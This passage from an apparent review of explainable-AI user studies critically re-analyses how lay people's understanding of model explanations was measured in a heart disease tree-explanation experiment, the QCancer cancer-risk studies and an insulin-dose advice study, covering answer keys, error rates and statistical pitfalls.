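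Suppose Tom reads a list that ranks the five features in Ruth's tree as smoking, age, blood pressure, diabetes and cholesterol, but remembers the order as age, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol. Five features make ten pairs. Tom has eight in the right order and two reversed, so his tau is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. A perfect order would score 1 and a completely reversed one −1. This measure makes sense only if the explanation ranks the features. Ruth's three rules don't, so Tom would mostly be guessing if he were asked for a ranking after reading them.

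### Choosing the answer key

Every score so far depends on the key, the set of features counted as correct, which researchers have to choose. Sivaprasad and colleagues used a different rule for each type of explanation. The key was the features on the patient's path through the tree for a local explanation, all the features in the tree for a global explanation, and the features with a score above zero for SHAP.

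Applied to Ruth, these rules produce three different keys. SHAP gives credit only to smoking and age, the path also includes blood pressure, and the whole tree adds diabetes and cholesterol. Here are the errors in understanding for the same three sets of ticks under each key:

| Key | Features in the key | Tom | Maya | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP score above zero | 2 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
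| Features on the path | 3 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| All features in the tree | 5 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Maya gets a perfect score under the SHAP key, while Ben gets more than half the boxes wrong. Under the whole-tree key, the same ticks give them equal scores. Each key suits a different question, so none of them is wrong. Maya's answer is right if the question is which features account for Ruth's result compared with a healthy baseline patient, but incomplete if the question is which features the model can use.

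The wording of the question should therefore match the answer key. On the first page of the heart disease survey, people had to select all the features they thought important. Tom could defend leaving out blood pressure under that wording, because Ruth would be at high risk whether her reading was normal or high. If the key includes every feature on the path, the question should be about which features the model checked. If the key includes the whole tree, the question should be about patients in general. Otherwise someone who ticks only what applied to Ruth will lose marks for answering the question as written.

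With SHAP, researchers also have to choose a cut-off. Suppose a different model gives a patient these scores: smoking 0.30, age 0.20, blood pressure 0.04, BMI 0.01 and cholesterol −0.08. The negative score means her cholesterol lowered the predicted risk.

| Cut-off | Key |
|---|---|
| Above zero | Smoking, age, blood pressure, BMI |
| Above 0.05 | Smoking, age |
| Above 0.05 in either direction | Smoking, age, cholesterol |

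A person who ticks smoking, age and cholesterol gets full marks under the last of these cut-offs. With a cut-off of zero, she makes three errors. She leaves out two features that raised the risk slightly, and she includes cholesterol, which lowered the risk by more than either of them raised it. The zero cut-off makes sense if the explanation shows only the features that raised the risk, as the lists in the heart disease experiment did. If a chart shows effects in both directions, this cut-off would count a correct reading as wrong.

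Some features are hard to classify under any rule. If a hospital has separate models for men and women, gender determines which model applies but isn't a feature of either. In the heart disease experiment, the error counts suggest that gender was in the answer key for all four tree explanations, although each tree covered patients of only one gender.

All these keys record what the explanation showed, and an explanation can itself be wrong about the model.

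### Other tasks with right answers

Feature selection is one of several tasks that researchers can mark as right or wrong. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists many of the others. It cites Lipton's argument that asking people to predict a model's output is reasonable only if the model is simple enough for a person to follow, and that more complex models call for simpler tasks. One example the survey gives of a simpler task is asking people which features the model uses.

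*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) describes understanding as six groups of abilities: recognising what a piece of information means, assessing whether an output is adequate, predicting what the system will do, intervening to get a particular result, explaining how the system works, and designing a system. The table uses the first five to compare what the tasks demand. Its questions are about Ruth and her tree, except the one in the top row, which uses the two-feature model from the earlier Occlusion-1 example.

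| Task | Example question | Right answer | Main ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a number | What does "smoking: 25 points" mean? | The predicted risk would be 25 points lower if the patient didn't smoke | Recognising |
| Feature selection | Which features does the model use? | The five in the tree | Recognising, or part of explaining |
| Effect of one feature | Would a high blood pressure reading change Ruth's prediction? | No | Predicting |
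| Forward simulation | What would the model predict for a smoker of 50 with normal blood pressure? | Low risk | Predicting |
| Manipulation | Which single change would put Ruth at low risk in the model? | Not smoking, or being under 65 | Intervening |
| Failure prediction | Is the model wrong about this patient? | Depends on what happened to the patient | Assessing |

Feature selection appears twice in the last column because its difficulty depends on whether participants can see the explanation while they answer. Sivaprasad and colleagues put the explanation and the second tick list on the same page, so a participant could do well by matching words between the two. Speith and colleagues treat identifying influential features as a partial explanation of an output, and a person who does this from memory shows more than reading ability. In their view, a complete explanation of a decision tree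 would also describe how its tests are organised and interact, which a tick list can't record.

A common variation is to ask for only the top features. The review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues quotes a question from Morais and colleagues about which three factors most influenced a cancer diagnosis. This requires people to compare how much each feature mattered as well as recognize which features were involved, and it avoids rewarding people who select every feature.

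A feature selection question is fair only if the explanation contains the information needed to answer it. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants generally identified the top features correctly from a SHAP chart. Four of them also used the chart to work out whether raising a feature's value would raise or lower the score, although the chart didn't show this. When the explanation instead listed the smallest changes that would lead to a better score, seven participants assumed that the features in it were the most important ones. That doesn't follow, because an important feature may be hard to change or may not need changing. If such a guess matches the answer key, it is marked correct despite the faulty reasoning.

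One solution is to let people answer that they can't tell. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) had 200 online participants read explanations of models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, a chart of overall feature importance can show that glucose matters most to a model, but not that a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk. For all four types of explanation, participants found it easier to judge the statement that the explanation covered than to recognise that the other was impossible to infer.

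The right answer depends on which explanation a person has seen. Take the statement "Diabetes never affects this model's predictions". Someone who has read Ruth's global explanation should call it false, while someone who has read only her local explanation should answer that they can't tell. A tick list has no "can't tell" option, so an empty diabetes box might mean "the model doesn't use this" or "I have no idea", and both get the same mark.

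Prior knowledge is a problem for all of these tasks, because a person who knows that smoking is bad for the heart can select it without reading the explanation. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) describes one way to reduce the problem. Its participants predicted demand for rental bikes and then answered questions with five options. The right answers depended on how the model behaved in particular ranges of a feature, so general intuition about when people like to cycle was not enough. Another set of questions, with six options, asked where the model made large errors. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time with five options and about 17% with six, so these scores have a clear chance level, unlike the error in understanding.

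Forward simulation, or predicting the model's output for a given case, also has a clear chance level. Baer and colleagues showed 200 people curves with highlighted regions and asked whether an AI would put each curve in class A or class B. The true class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve was a peak or a valley, so medical or everyday knowledge was no help. Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each one, and then classified 20 more without seeing it, so they could not copy it. The score was the proportion of the last 20 that they predicted correctly, and guessing would give 0.50 on average. With only 20 curves, about one guesser in four would get at least 12 right.

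Some cases are also harder to predict than others, so two people with the same number of correct answers may not have done equally well if they saw different cases. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) adjusts its scores for difficulty. It also distinguishes functional understanding, which lets a person operate a system, from structural understanding, which is knowledge of how the system works inside. Forward simulation tests functional understanding. Feature selection tests a small part of structural understanding, because it covers what goes into the model but not how the model combines it.

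A person can have one kind of understanding without the other. After the prediction task, Baer and colleagues asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used, and some who had predicted its decisions accurately described the wrong pattern. Conversely, someone could correctly tick all five features in Ruth's tree and still not know what the model would predict for a 50-year-old smoker with normal blood pressure, because the prediction depends on how the rules combine the features.

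## What did the heart disease experiment find?

Sivaprasad and colleagues used the heart disease experiment to test whether global explanations help lay users understand an AI's reasoning better than local ones do, and whether this depends on how complex the explanations are. On average, participants rated five explanations as about equally understandable and complete, but the same participants made four times as many errors after the worst explanation as after the best. Part of that difference comes from the answer key, and some of the researchers' conclusions are much better supported than others.

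### Four trees and fifty recruits

The patient records came from Busselton, in Australia. They covered 2,874 people and showed who had developed coronary heart disease within ten years. After preparing the data, the researchers had 2,669 records with 11 features each. They built each of the four small trees from the records of one gender and a limited age range:

| Scenario | Patients covered | Records | End points | Accuracy |
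|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and local-easy | Women aged 70–79 | 116 | 6 | 78.4% |
| Local-hard | Men aged 60–70 | 163 | 9 | 77.3% |
| Global-easy | Women aged 60–84 | 382 | 6 | 82.5% |
| Global-hard | Men aged 65–70 | 108 | 10 | 85.4% |

The researchers measured the trees' accuracy on the same records they used to build the trees, so the trees would probably do worse on new patients. This matters little here because the experiment tested people's understanding of the trees, not the trees' accuracy.

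The hard scenarios used larger trees and also included facts that seem to point the wrong way, such as a normal body mass index (BMI) in a rule for high risk. The program put these facts after "even if". If people do worse on a hard scenario, we can't tell whether the larger tree or the surprising facts caused it. The comparison of local with global explanations has a similar weakness, because they came from different trees about different patients. Only the SHAP and local-easy explanations used the same tree.

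The researchers recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded one person who spent less than a minute on several scenarios. Of the other 49, 40 were aged 18 to 30, and 30 had a first language other than English. The survey took 26 minutes on average and paid £6.

Every participant filled in both tick lists and the three ratings for all five scenarios. The statement about length was "This explanation is long and uses more words than required".

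### Level ratings, rising errors

The table shows the averages, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | SHAP | Local-easy | Local-hard | Global-easy | Global-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability rating | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Completeness rating | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Wordiness rating | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Change in mental model | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
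| Error in understanding | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

On the original five-level scale, the understandability ratings would range from 3.64 to 3.96, just below "agree". The global-hard explanation received the highest rating, but participants made the most errors after reading it. They got an average of 3.3 of the 11 boxes wrong, compared with 0.8 for local-easy.

The researchers compared the scenarios with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes each person's difference between two scenarios, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the positive or negative ones dominate. The researchers made nine comparisons on each of the five measures. With that many tests, some will look significant by chance, so they set the significance threshold at 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05.

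By this standard, none of the differences in understandability or completeness was significant, but participants found the global explanations much wordier. They also made significantly more errors with global tree explanations than with local ones at both levels of difficulty, and significantly more with hard explanations than with easy ones of the same kind. These differences in error would remain significant under a strict correction for all 45 tests, which would lower the threshold to about 0.001. SHAP's error score did not differ significantly from that of either local tree explanation.

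### Most of the errors were omissions

The paper's appendix lists how many people wrongly ticked or wrongly left out each feature. This makes it possible to separate omissions from false alarms and to account for how many features were correct. This report calculated the following figures from those counts. In each scenario, each of the 49 people had 11 boxes to tick or leave blank, making 539 chances for error.

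| | SHAP | Local-easy | Local-hard | Global-easy | Global-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 46 | 32 | 66 | 85 | 139 |
| False alarms | 21 | 6 | 7 | 17 | 22 |
| Total errors | 67 | 38 | 73 | 102 | 161 |
| Features in key (inferred) | 5 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Omission rate | 19% | 16% | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| False-alarm rate | 7% | 2% | 2% | 9% | 11% |
| Recall minus false-alarm rate | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

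Dividing the total errors by 539 gives the published error scores to within 0.01. People often left out features that the explanation mentioned, and these omissions made up 83% of all errors. They rarely added features that it did not mention.

Global explanations have higher error scores partly because their answer keys are longer. The published error score is higher for global-easy (0.19) than for local-hard (0.13), but people missed similar shares of the correct features, 25% and 27% respectively. Global-easy still scores slightly lower on recall minus the false-alarm rate, because it led to more false alarms.

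Key length doesn't fully explain the omissions, because at each level of difficulty the omission rate for the global explanation was still about one and a half times the rate for the local one. Global-hard remains the worst of the five by a wide margin.

These rates depend on the inferred answer keys. A feature must have been in the key if anyone lost a mark for leaving it out, and outside the key if anyone lost a mark for ticking it. These rules determine the full key for SHAP and global-easy. In each of the other three scenarios, one to three features had no errors of either kind. The table counts these features as outside the key, which assumes that nobody ticked them. They could instead have been in the key, but only if all 49 people ticked them.

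This is unlikely but possible, since only one person missed BMI in local-easy. If both unsettled features in local-hard were in its key, its omission rate would be 19% and it would regain part of its advantage over global-easy. Global-hard has one unsettled feature, diabetes. If diabetes were in the key, global-hard's omission rate would be 35%, still the highest.

Sivaprasad and colleagues attribute most of the errors to features related to cholesterol, and suggest that participants chose the wrong one through inattention or because the medical terms were unfamiliar. The four cholesterol and blood-fat features do account for more than half of the errors in local-hard, global-easy and global-hard. But in those three scenarios, participants left out a correct blood-fat feature 161 times and ticked a wrong one only 32 times, so mix-ups between similar names can explain at most a fifth of these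 omissions. In the rest, participants left out the correct feature without ticking a wrong blood-fat feature instead.

The "even if" clauses are a more promising explanation. In the hard scenarios, almost half or more of the participants left out a feature that appeared in such a clause. The researchers conclude that the wording was ambiguous.

### What counted as a correct answer

After reading each explanation, participants had to pick all the features they thought had influenced the prediction for that patient. But for global explanations, the answer key contained every feature in the tree, so someone who ticked only the three features in Ruth's own rule would have an omission rate of 40%.

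The most common single error in the experiment may come from the mismatch between the question and the answer key. After the global-easy explanation, 37 of the 49 participants left out HDL cholesterol. If the patient's own rule mentioned it, they overlooked or misread it, but if only another rule did, many of them may have understood the explanation and answered the question as asked. The error counts don't show which happened, so the mismatch may account for part of the remaining difference between local and global explanations.

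The answer key included gender for all four tree explanations, although gender could not change any prediction within a single-gender tree. It was probably included because the program put the patient's age and gender in a header above each of these explanations.

The SHAP and local-easy explanations came from the same tree, but only the local-easy answer key included gender. Three people ticked gender after reading the SHAP list, and each lost a mark. After reading the local-easy explanation, 41 people ticked it and were marked correct. The likely reason for the difference is that only the local-easy explanation mentioned gender. Participants seem to have ticked what they saw in the text, so their answers may not be good evidence of what they believed about the model.

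How gender is marked also affects which explanation looks best. If ticking it had counted as an error for local-easy, as it did for SHAP, the error score for local-easy would rise from 0.07 to 0.13. It would then be level with SHAP instead of well ahead. If gender is left out of the scoring altogether, the omission rates for the tree explanations become:

| | Local-easy | Local-hard | Global-easy | Global-hard |
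|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission rate with gender | 16% | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| Omission rate without gender | 16% | 27% | 21% | 39% |

Global-easy now has a lower omission rate than local-hard, while global-hard is still the worst.

The SHAP and local-easy keys also differed in other ways. HDL cholesterol and drinking were in the SHAP key but apparently not in the path key, and they account for 22 of the 46 omissions with SHAP. A person who understood the tree perfectly would have to tick different boxes depending on which explanation she had just read. Because the two error scores measure how accurately people picked up the contents of two different lists, they can't show which explanation gave people a better understanding of the tree.

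### Did people's answers improve?

After reading an explanation, people changed between three and five of their 11 answers on average (change scores of 0.28 to 0.42). Sivaprasad and colleagues tested whether the amount of change differed between explanations. Their results therefore do not show that people's mental models stayed the same, although they refer to a lack of significant changes in them.

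The researchers did not report how many errors people made before reading, but the published averages set a lower limit on that number. Suppose someone changes five answers and ends up with one error. At most one of her changes can have introduced an error, so the other four must have corrected errors that she started with. In general:

error before ≥ change in mental model − error after

The same rule holds for averages. It gives these limits, which are again this report's own calculation:

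| | SHAP | Local-easy | Local-hard | Global-easy | Global-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error before (at least) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Error after | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

On average, people's answers must have moved closer to the key after they saw SHAP or either local tree explanation. For SHAP, the error score fell by at least 0.18, or about two features. After the global explanations, the answers may have moved closer or further away. The local explanations therefore did more than the researchers' comment about mental models suggests, at least in getting people to tick the features the explanation listed. However, people could have copied those features, because the explanation was on the same page as the second tick list.

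The order of the explanations may also have contributed to SHAP's large change score. Every participant saw the SHAP explanation first, so they made their initial ticks in that scenario with only their own beliefs about heart disease to go on. By the later scenarios, they had seen what sort of features the AI used, so their initial ticks may have been closer to the key and needed less correction.

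The fixed order could also have affected the ratings. The researchers say it may explain why SHAP was rated slightly lower than local-easy, because participants were new to the task and had no other explanation to compare SHAP with.

Some evidence suggests that the order in which people see an AI's correct and incorrect answers matters little. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) showed 713 people blurred photographs in which an AI had supposedly marked the face with a box. Participants confirmed the box or moved it. In the first of two experiments, the AI was right 60% of the time overall, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% for some participants and fell from 80% to 40% for others. The order had only small effects on how people corrected the boxes, and none on how accurate and trustworthy they thought the AI was.

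This is only limited reassurance about SHAP. Pesenti and colleagues varied the order of good and bad outputs, whereas the concern in the heart disease experiment is which type of explanation came first. Their participants also practised on six images before the task began, which would remove much of the confusion of a first attempt.

### Were the ratings really equal?

A non-significant difference between two ratings doesn't show that the ratings are equal. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant result. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of such articles misread the result as a sign that there is no effect.

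How much the result tells us depends on how large a difference the study could have detected. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two explanations that the same 49 people have rated. With a threshold of 0.01, the smallest difference that gives them this chance is roughly:

(2.58 + 0.84) / √49 = 0.49

The 2.58 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The result is in standard deviations of the difference between each person's two ratings. If that standard deviation were one level on the five-level scale, the average ratings would have to differ by about half a level. The formula is for a test on averages, but the Wilcoxon test gives a similar answer.

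Many real effects are smaller than this. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) suggests 0.4 standard deviations as a first estimate of the smallest effect worth detecting in psychology. Brysbaert calculates that a study with 52 people has an 80% chance of detecting such an effect at the usual threshold of 0.05, but only a 60% chance at 0.01. The heart disease experiment could therefore easily have missed a moderate difference in ratings.

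The published results contain hints of a difference between the explanations. Participants rated global-hard as more complete than SHAP, with a p-value of 0.02, which misses the researchers' threshold but would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. The largest gap in understandability was between the same two explanations, at 0.08, or about a third of a level on the rating scale.

The best evidence against relying on ratings comes from comparing the two global explanations. Their keys are the same length, people found them about equally wordy, and the "another patient" statement should not favour one over the other. The omission rate rose from 25% for global-easy to 41% for global-hard, but the understandability rating went from 0.72 to 0.74. A designer who had only the ratings would have had no reason to suspect that global-hard led to more omissions.

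The ratings matched errors more closely for the local explanations. From local-easy to local-hard, errors rose while understandability fell from 0.71 to 0.67 and completeness from 0.69 to 0.63. Neither fall was significant, but a larger study might have confirmed them. The experiment therefore shows one clear case in which the ratings did not reflect a large increase in errors, but it doesn't show that ratings are unrelated to errors in general.

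### Three kinds of reader?

Similar averages can hide opposite preferences. If half the participants loved local explanations and the other half loved global ones, both kinds would get middling ratings. Sivaprasad and colleagues looked for such a split with k-means clustering, a method that sorts people into a chosen number of groups. It puts each person in the group whose average scores are closest to their own, recalculates the averages, and repeats until nobody moves. The researchers used the ratings and the scores from the tick lists, and arrived at three groups:

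| Group | People | The researchers' description | Completeness: local vs global | Understandability: local vs global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | Strongly prefer and understand local explanations | p ≤ 0.001 | p ≤ 0.001 |
| 2 | 22 | Rate global explanations highest, but with weaker preferences | p = 0.02 | p = 0.01 |
| 3 | 16 | Strongly prefer global explanations, but criticise the wording | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 |

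The paper concludes that most people preferred global explanations and a smaller group preferred local ones. It describes the third group as more detail-oriented and notes that this group made fewer errors on global explanations than the second. All three groups made more errors with global explanations than with local ones, so a preference for global explanations did not mean that people understood them better.

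The researchers formed the groups from the ratings and then tested the same ratings for differences, which can produce significant results from chance alone. Suppose 48 people have no lasting preference, and each rates one explanation a little higher than the other by chance. If one group contains the 24 who favoured the local explanation and the other contains the 24 who favoured the global one, every difference within a group points the same way. The Wilcoxon test would give a p-value of about one in eight million for each group, although nobody has a real preference. K-means uses several measures at once and won't divide people this neatly, but it also biases the p-values downwards.

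Statisticians call this double dipping. Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-clustering difference testing* that a clustering method always produces groups, even when none exist. They generated 200 values from a single bell curve, split them into two clusters, and tested whether the clusters differed. Across 2,000 repetitions, the test gave far too many false positives. In *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, Chen and Witten (2022) found the same problem when they divided 100 random points into three clusters with the method used in the heart disease experiment.

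Both papers concern differences between clusters, whereas the heart disease tests compared explanations within each cluster. The problem arises in both cases because the same data define the groups and provide the evidence about them.

The results for the second and third groups are weak because their p-values are at or above the 0.01 threshold. The researchers acknowledge that only the first group's preferences are significant at the 0.001 level. Across all 49 people, comparing local with global explanations gave p-values of 0.42 for completeness and 0.44 for understandability. These results therefore give little support to the claim that a majority preferred global explanations.

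People may well differ in what they like. The third group's written criticisms of the wording are better evidence of this than the tests, because the comments were not among the scores used for clustering. The researchers could also test the groups more fairly with the existing data by forming groups from the easy scenarios alone and checking whether the same preferences appear in the hard ones.

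The researchers found no demographic pattern that explained the second group's preferences, and suggest that the groups may have different cognitive styles. But they did not measure cognitive style, and we would also expect no such pattern if chance had created much of the grouping.

The paper also reports that hard scenarios led to significantly more errors even within the groups, but this does not match its published figures. Of the six comparisons, one local and one global for each group, only one has a p-value below 0.01. For easy against hard global explanations, the three p-values are 0.66, 0.35 and 0.40. Even if all three groups did worse on the hard explanation, the combined p-value would be about 0.2. This is hard to reconcile with the p-value of 0.001 or less for all participants together, so one of the sets of results may contain a mistake.

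### Young recruits and real patients

The trees covered patients aged 60 to 84, but most participants were under 30. They were reading about a stranger's risk of a disease that few people their age worry about. Sivaprasad and colleagues acknowledge that crowdsourced participants don't represent real patients, and that the participants' age may have biased the ratings. Older patients might read more carefully because the result matters to them, or less carefully because it frightens them. They would probably also know more about cholesterol tests.

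The researchers list other limitations. The dataset was small, and many risk predictors in real use are regression models, not trees. They did not try to find the best way to write a global explanation, so poor results for their version don't show that all global explanations would do badly. The explanations also expressed probability and confidence in words such as "possibly", and the researchers did not test how participants understood them.

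The researchers planned to repeat the evaluation with patients. In their later IVF study, a small step in that direction, Sivaprasad and colleagues surveyed 11 people with experience of the treatment. Participants said whether they understood the OPIS results (yes, no or partially), then answered comprehension questions about the graph. On a scale from 0 to 1, self-reported understanding averaged 0.86 and comprehension scores averaged 0.76.

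Felt understanding had a correlation of −0.4 with the score, so people who felt they understood more tended to score lower. But with only 11 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.3. Felt understanding rose with trust, with a correlation of 0.75. The survey tested the existing OPIS page and did not compare local with global explanations, so it can't confirm or overturn the heart disease results.

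Users in the IVF study also wanted to know why the modellers had included some features and ignored others, which the heart disease survey had not asked about. In *Patients want to know what information an AI model considers*, Reiter (2025), who co-wrote both studies, writes that he found this the most striking result. He lists several possible reasons for ignoring a feature. The data or earlier research may show that it makes little difference, there may be too few patients with it to tell, or the world may have changed since the modellers collected their data.

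Reiter says that, as a user, he would care more about whether a model had properly considered his unusual circumstances, and whether it was out of date, than about how it reached its prediction. One input to OPIS, for example, is how long a couple has been trying to conceive, which makes little sense for a woman in a lesbian relationship who has gone straight to IVF. The tick list in the heart disease experiment contained only the 11 features in the patient data, so it could test whether people knew which of those the model used, but not whether a patient with an unlisted condition understood why it was missing.

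## Do other health studies with lay people find the same gap?

In the heart disease experiment, people rated the explanations about equally but made far more errors with some than with others. In the QCancer experiments by Rago and colleagues, members of the public rated one explanation clearly above another, but their answers about what the numbers meant were close to guesswork for both. In other health studies, ratings and accuracy sometimes agree, and some studies measured only one of them.

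### Text felt clearer

Rago and colleagues ran the same survey with two groups. The first group, 94 English-speaking adults from Prolific (after exclusions), stood in for patients. Only two of them had ever used a medical AI tool. The second group, 69 medical students at UK universities, stood in for health professionals.

Each participant read four short descriptions of invented patients whose symptoms could point to gastro-oesophageal cancer. Each description came with QCancer's estimate of the patient's risk and an explanation of that estimate. Two explanations were SHAP charts, and the other two used Occlusion-1, which half of the participants saw as charts and half as sentences. For each method, one patient was at low risk and one at high risk, divided at 3%, the level at which British guidelines recommend referral for suspected cancer. The cases appeared in random order, which avoids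 the fixed-order problem of the heart disease experiment.

After each case, participants named the most important feature according to the explanation. They then rated, from 0 to 10, how well they thought they understood the explanation and how much they trusted it. These are the average ratings of understanding:

| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
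| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Both groups rated Occlusion-1 above SHAP overall, as the researchers had expected, because Occlusion-1 is the simpler method. But among the public, ratings of the two methods did not visibly differ when both were shown as charts. Occlusion-1's advantage came from its text explanations, which people rated 0.80 points above the SHAP charts after adjustment for differences between participants and cases (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.19). The students also rated the text reliably higher than the SHAP charts. They preferred Occlusion-1 charts to SHAP charts by nearly as much, but that difference could have been due to chance.

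The public's trust followed a similar pattern, averaging 5.41 for text, 5.06 for Occlusion-1 charts and 4.82 for SHAP charts. Only the difference between text and SHAP charts was statistically significant.

Rago and colleagues cite a study by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay users preferred visual explanations to textual ones but misinterpreted them more often. A designer who relied on preference alone would therefore have chosen the visual format.

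### What does 30.8% mean?

On a new page after each case, participants chose the best of four descriptions of the percentages they had just seen. One was right for Occlusion-1, another was right for SHAP, and two were always wrong. The invented 65-year-old smoker with a predicted risk of 31.9% shows how much the choice matters. Her Occlusion-1 explanation gave difficulty swallowing a figure of 30.8%, which the four descriptions would interpret as follows:

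| Description of the percentage | What it would imply about her 30.8% | Right for |
|---|---|---|
| The change in predicted risk if the feature went back to its baseline value | Without the swallowing problem, her predicted risk would be about 1.1% | Occlusion-1 |
| The feature's typical importance across different combinations of the other features | Difficulty swallowing has this much weight on average, over many combinations | SHAP |
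| The feature's share of the predicted risk | Difficulty swallowing accounts for 30.8 of the 31.9 points | Neither |
| The average predicted risk of patients with this feature | Patients with difficulty swallowing have an average predicted risk of 30.8% | Neither |

A patient who picks the wrong description could draw a harmful conclusion. The same explanation gave heavy smoking a figure of 17.7%. The correct reading is that the model would put her risk at about 14.2% if she didn't smoke. A patient who takes the figure as an average would conclude that heavy smokers typically have a 17.7% risk of this cancer, which is alarming and has no basis in the explanation.

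Rago and colleagues reported the results as odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. To convert odds to a probability:

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, which is odds of one to three, or 0.33.

| | Odds of a right answer | As a percentage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, SHAP | 0.46 | 32% | 19% to 43% |
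| Public, Occlusion-1 | 0.31 | 24% | 9% to 38% |
| Students, SHAP | 0.32 | 24% | 11% to 47% |
| Students, Occlusion-1 | 0.64 | 39% | 28% to 52% |

Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 is reliably better than guessing. The percentages are estimates for a typical participant from a statistical model that accounts for differences between people, so they may differ somewhat from the raw share of correct answers.

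The public's 32% and 24% don't show that SHAP was easier to understand. When the researchers compared the two methods directly, the odds of a right answer were 1.14 times as high for Occlusion-1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 0.73 to 1.78, so a moderate difference is still possible. For instance, if 25% of people recognised the SHAP definition, an odds ratio of 1.78 would mean that 37% recognised the Occlusion-1 definition, and most people would still be wrong.

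The public rated text higher than charts, but the researchers combined the chart and text versions of Occlusion-1 when they analysed the definition test. The results therefore don't show directly whether text readers did better than chart readers, though the combined score limits how much better they could have done. For text readers to have reached 40%, chart readers would have to have scored about 8%, far below what guessing would give. It is much more likely that the text felt clearer without giving people a noticeably better grasp of the numbers.

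Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have been too difficult, which would create a floor effect. If almost everyone scores at the level of guessing, a test can't show whether one explanation is better than another. They add that the descriptions were simple, so the poor results are still a reason to doubt that people understand feature attribution.

Both points seem fair. A note above each explanation had defined the percentages in words close to those of the right answer, so participants mainly had to remember a sentence from the previous page. But some participants might have failed to recognise the abstract definition in the test and still understood the percentages well enough to work out the smoker's predicted risk if she didn't smoke. Asking for that risk would have been a more practical question for Occlusion-1, although it can't be worked out from SHAP figures.

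### The same people could find the top feature

Participants did much better at naming the most important feature. Among the public, 72% named it correctly in at least three of their four cases, compared with 86% of the students. Someone picking at random from the six features in each explanation would do this less than 2% of the time.

Rago and colleagues used this task only as an attention check. They excluded five members of the public who got all four cases wrong, but did not treat the other answers as evidence of comprehension. The same question could easily have been the main test in a different study, where a success rate of 72% would have looked like good evidence that the explanations worked.

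Most of the people who found at least three top features could not have known what the percentages meant. Averaged over the two methods, 72% of the public found at least three top features, but the public chose the right definition only about 28% of the time. Even if every right answer had come from that 72%, they would have been right only about 39% of the time (0.28 / 0.72).

Naming the top feature required participants to find the largest figure in an explanation they could still see. In the published example, that figure is on the first line because the features are listed from largest to smallest. Explaining what the figure means required them to know what it compares the patient with. The two tests, both with right answers, therefore gave opposite impressions of the same participants, in addition to the gap between what people felt they understood and what they knew.

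Finding the top feature is still useful. A patient who learns that difficulty swallowing contributed most to her result knows which symptom to discuss with her doctor, but she can't work out from this alone how her predicted risk would change if the symptom went away.

### Rules and examples for insulin doses

Ratings were a better guide in an earlier pair of experiments, reported in *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021). The participants were Dutch adults of widely varying ages and education levels. They imagined that they had type 1 diabetes, which requires people to take insulin and adjust the dose to their circumstances. An invented AI system advised a higher or lower dose than usual before a meal. The researchers avoided actual patients because patients' existing knowledge and misconceptions vary a great deal.

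Each experiment had 45 participants in three groups. One group received no explanations. Another received rules, which gave the condition that led to the advice and the condition that would have changed it. For example, the dose might be lower because the temperature is below 10 degrees, when it would have been normal above 30. The third group received examples, which described a similar past day when the same advice had proved correct and a different day when other advice had been correct.

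In the first experiment, participants began with 18 practice cases. Each case listed three facts, such as hours of sleep, planned exercise and temperature, followed by the system's advice. Two of the groups also saw an explanation. The facts came from a set of nine, of which six affected the advice and three, including mood and caffeine, never did.

Participants then saw 30 new cases without advice or explanations. For each case, they predicted the system's advice and picked the fact they thought would decide it. This feature selection task was harder than those in the heart disease and QCancer experiments because participants couldn't copy the answer from an explanation on the page. Afterwards, they rated their understanding of the system on eight statements.

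People who saw rules were significantly better at picking the decisive fact than either of the other groups. They also rated their understanding of the system significantly higher than people who saw no explanations did. Examples made no reliable difference to either measure. On average, then, both measures favoured rules.

However, neither type of explanation made people significantly better at predicting the system's advice. The higher rating for rules was a good sign that they taught people which facts matter, but the experiment could not confirm that they also helped people anticipate its advice.

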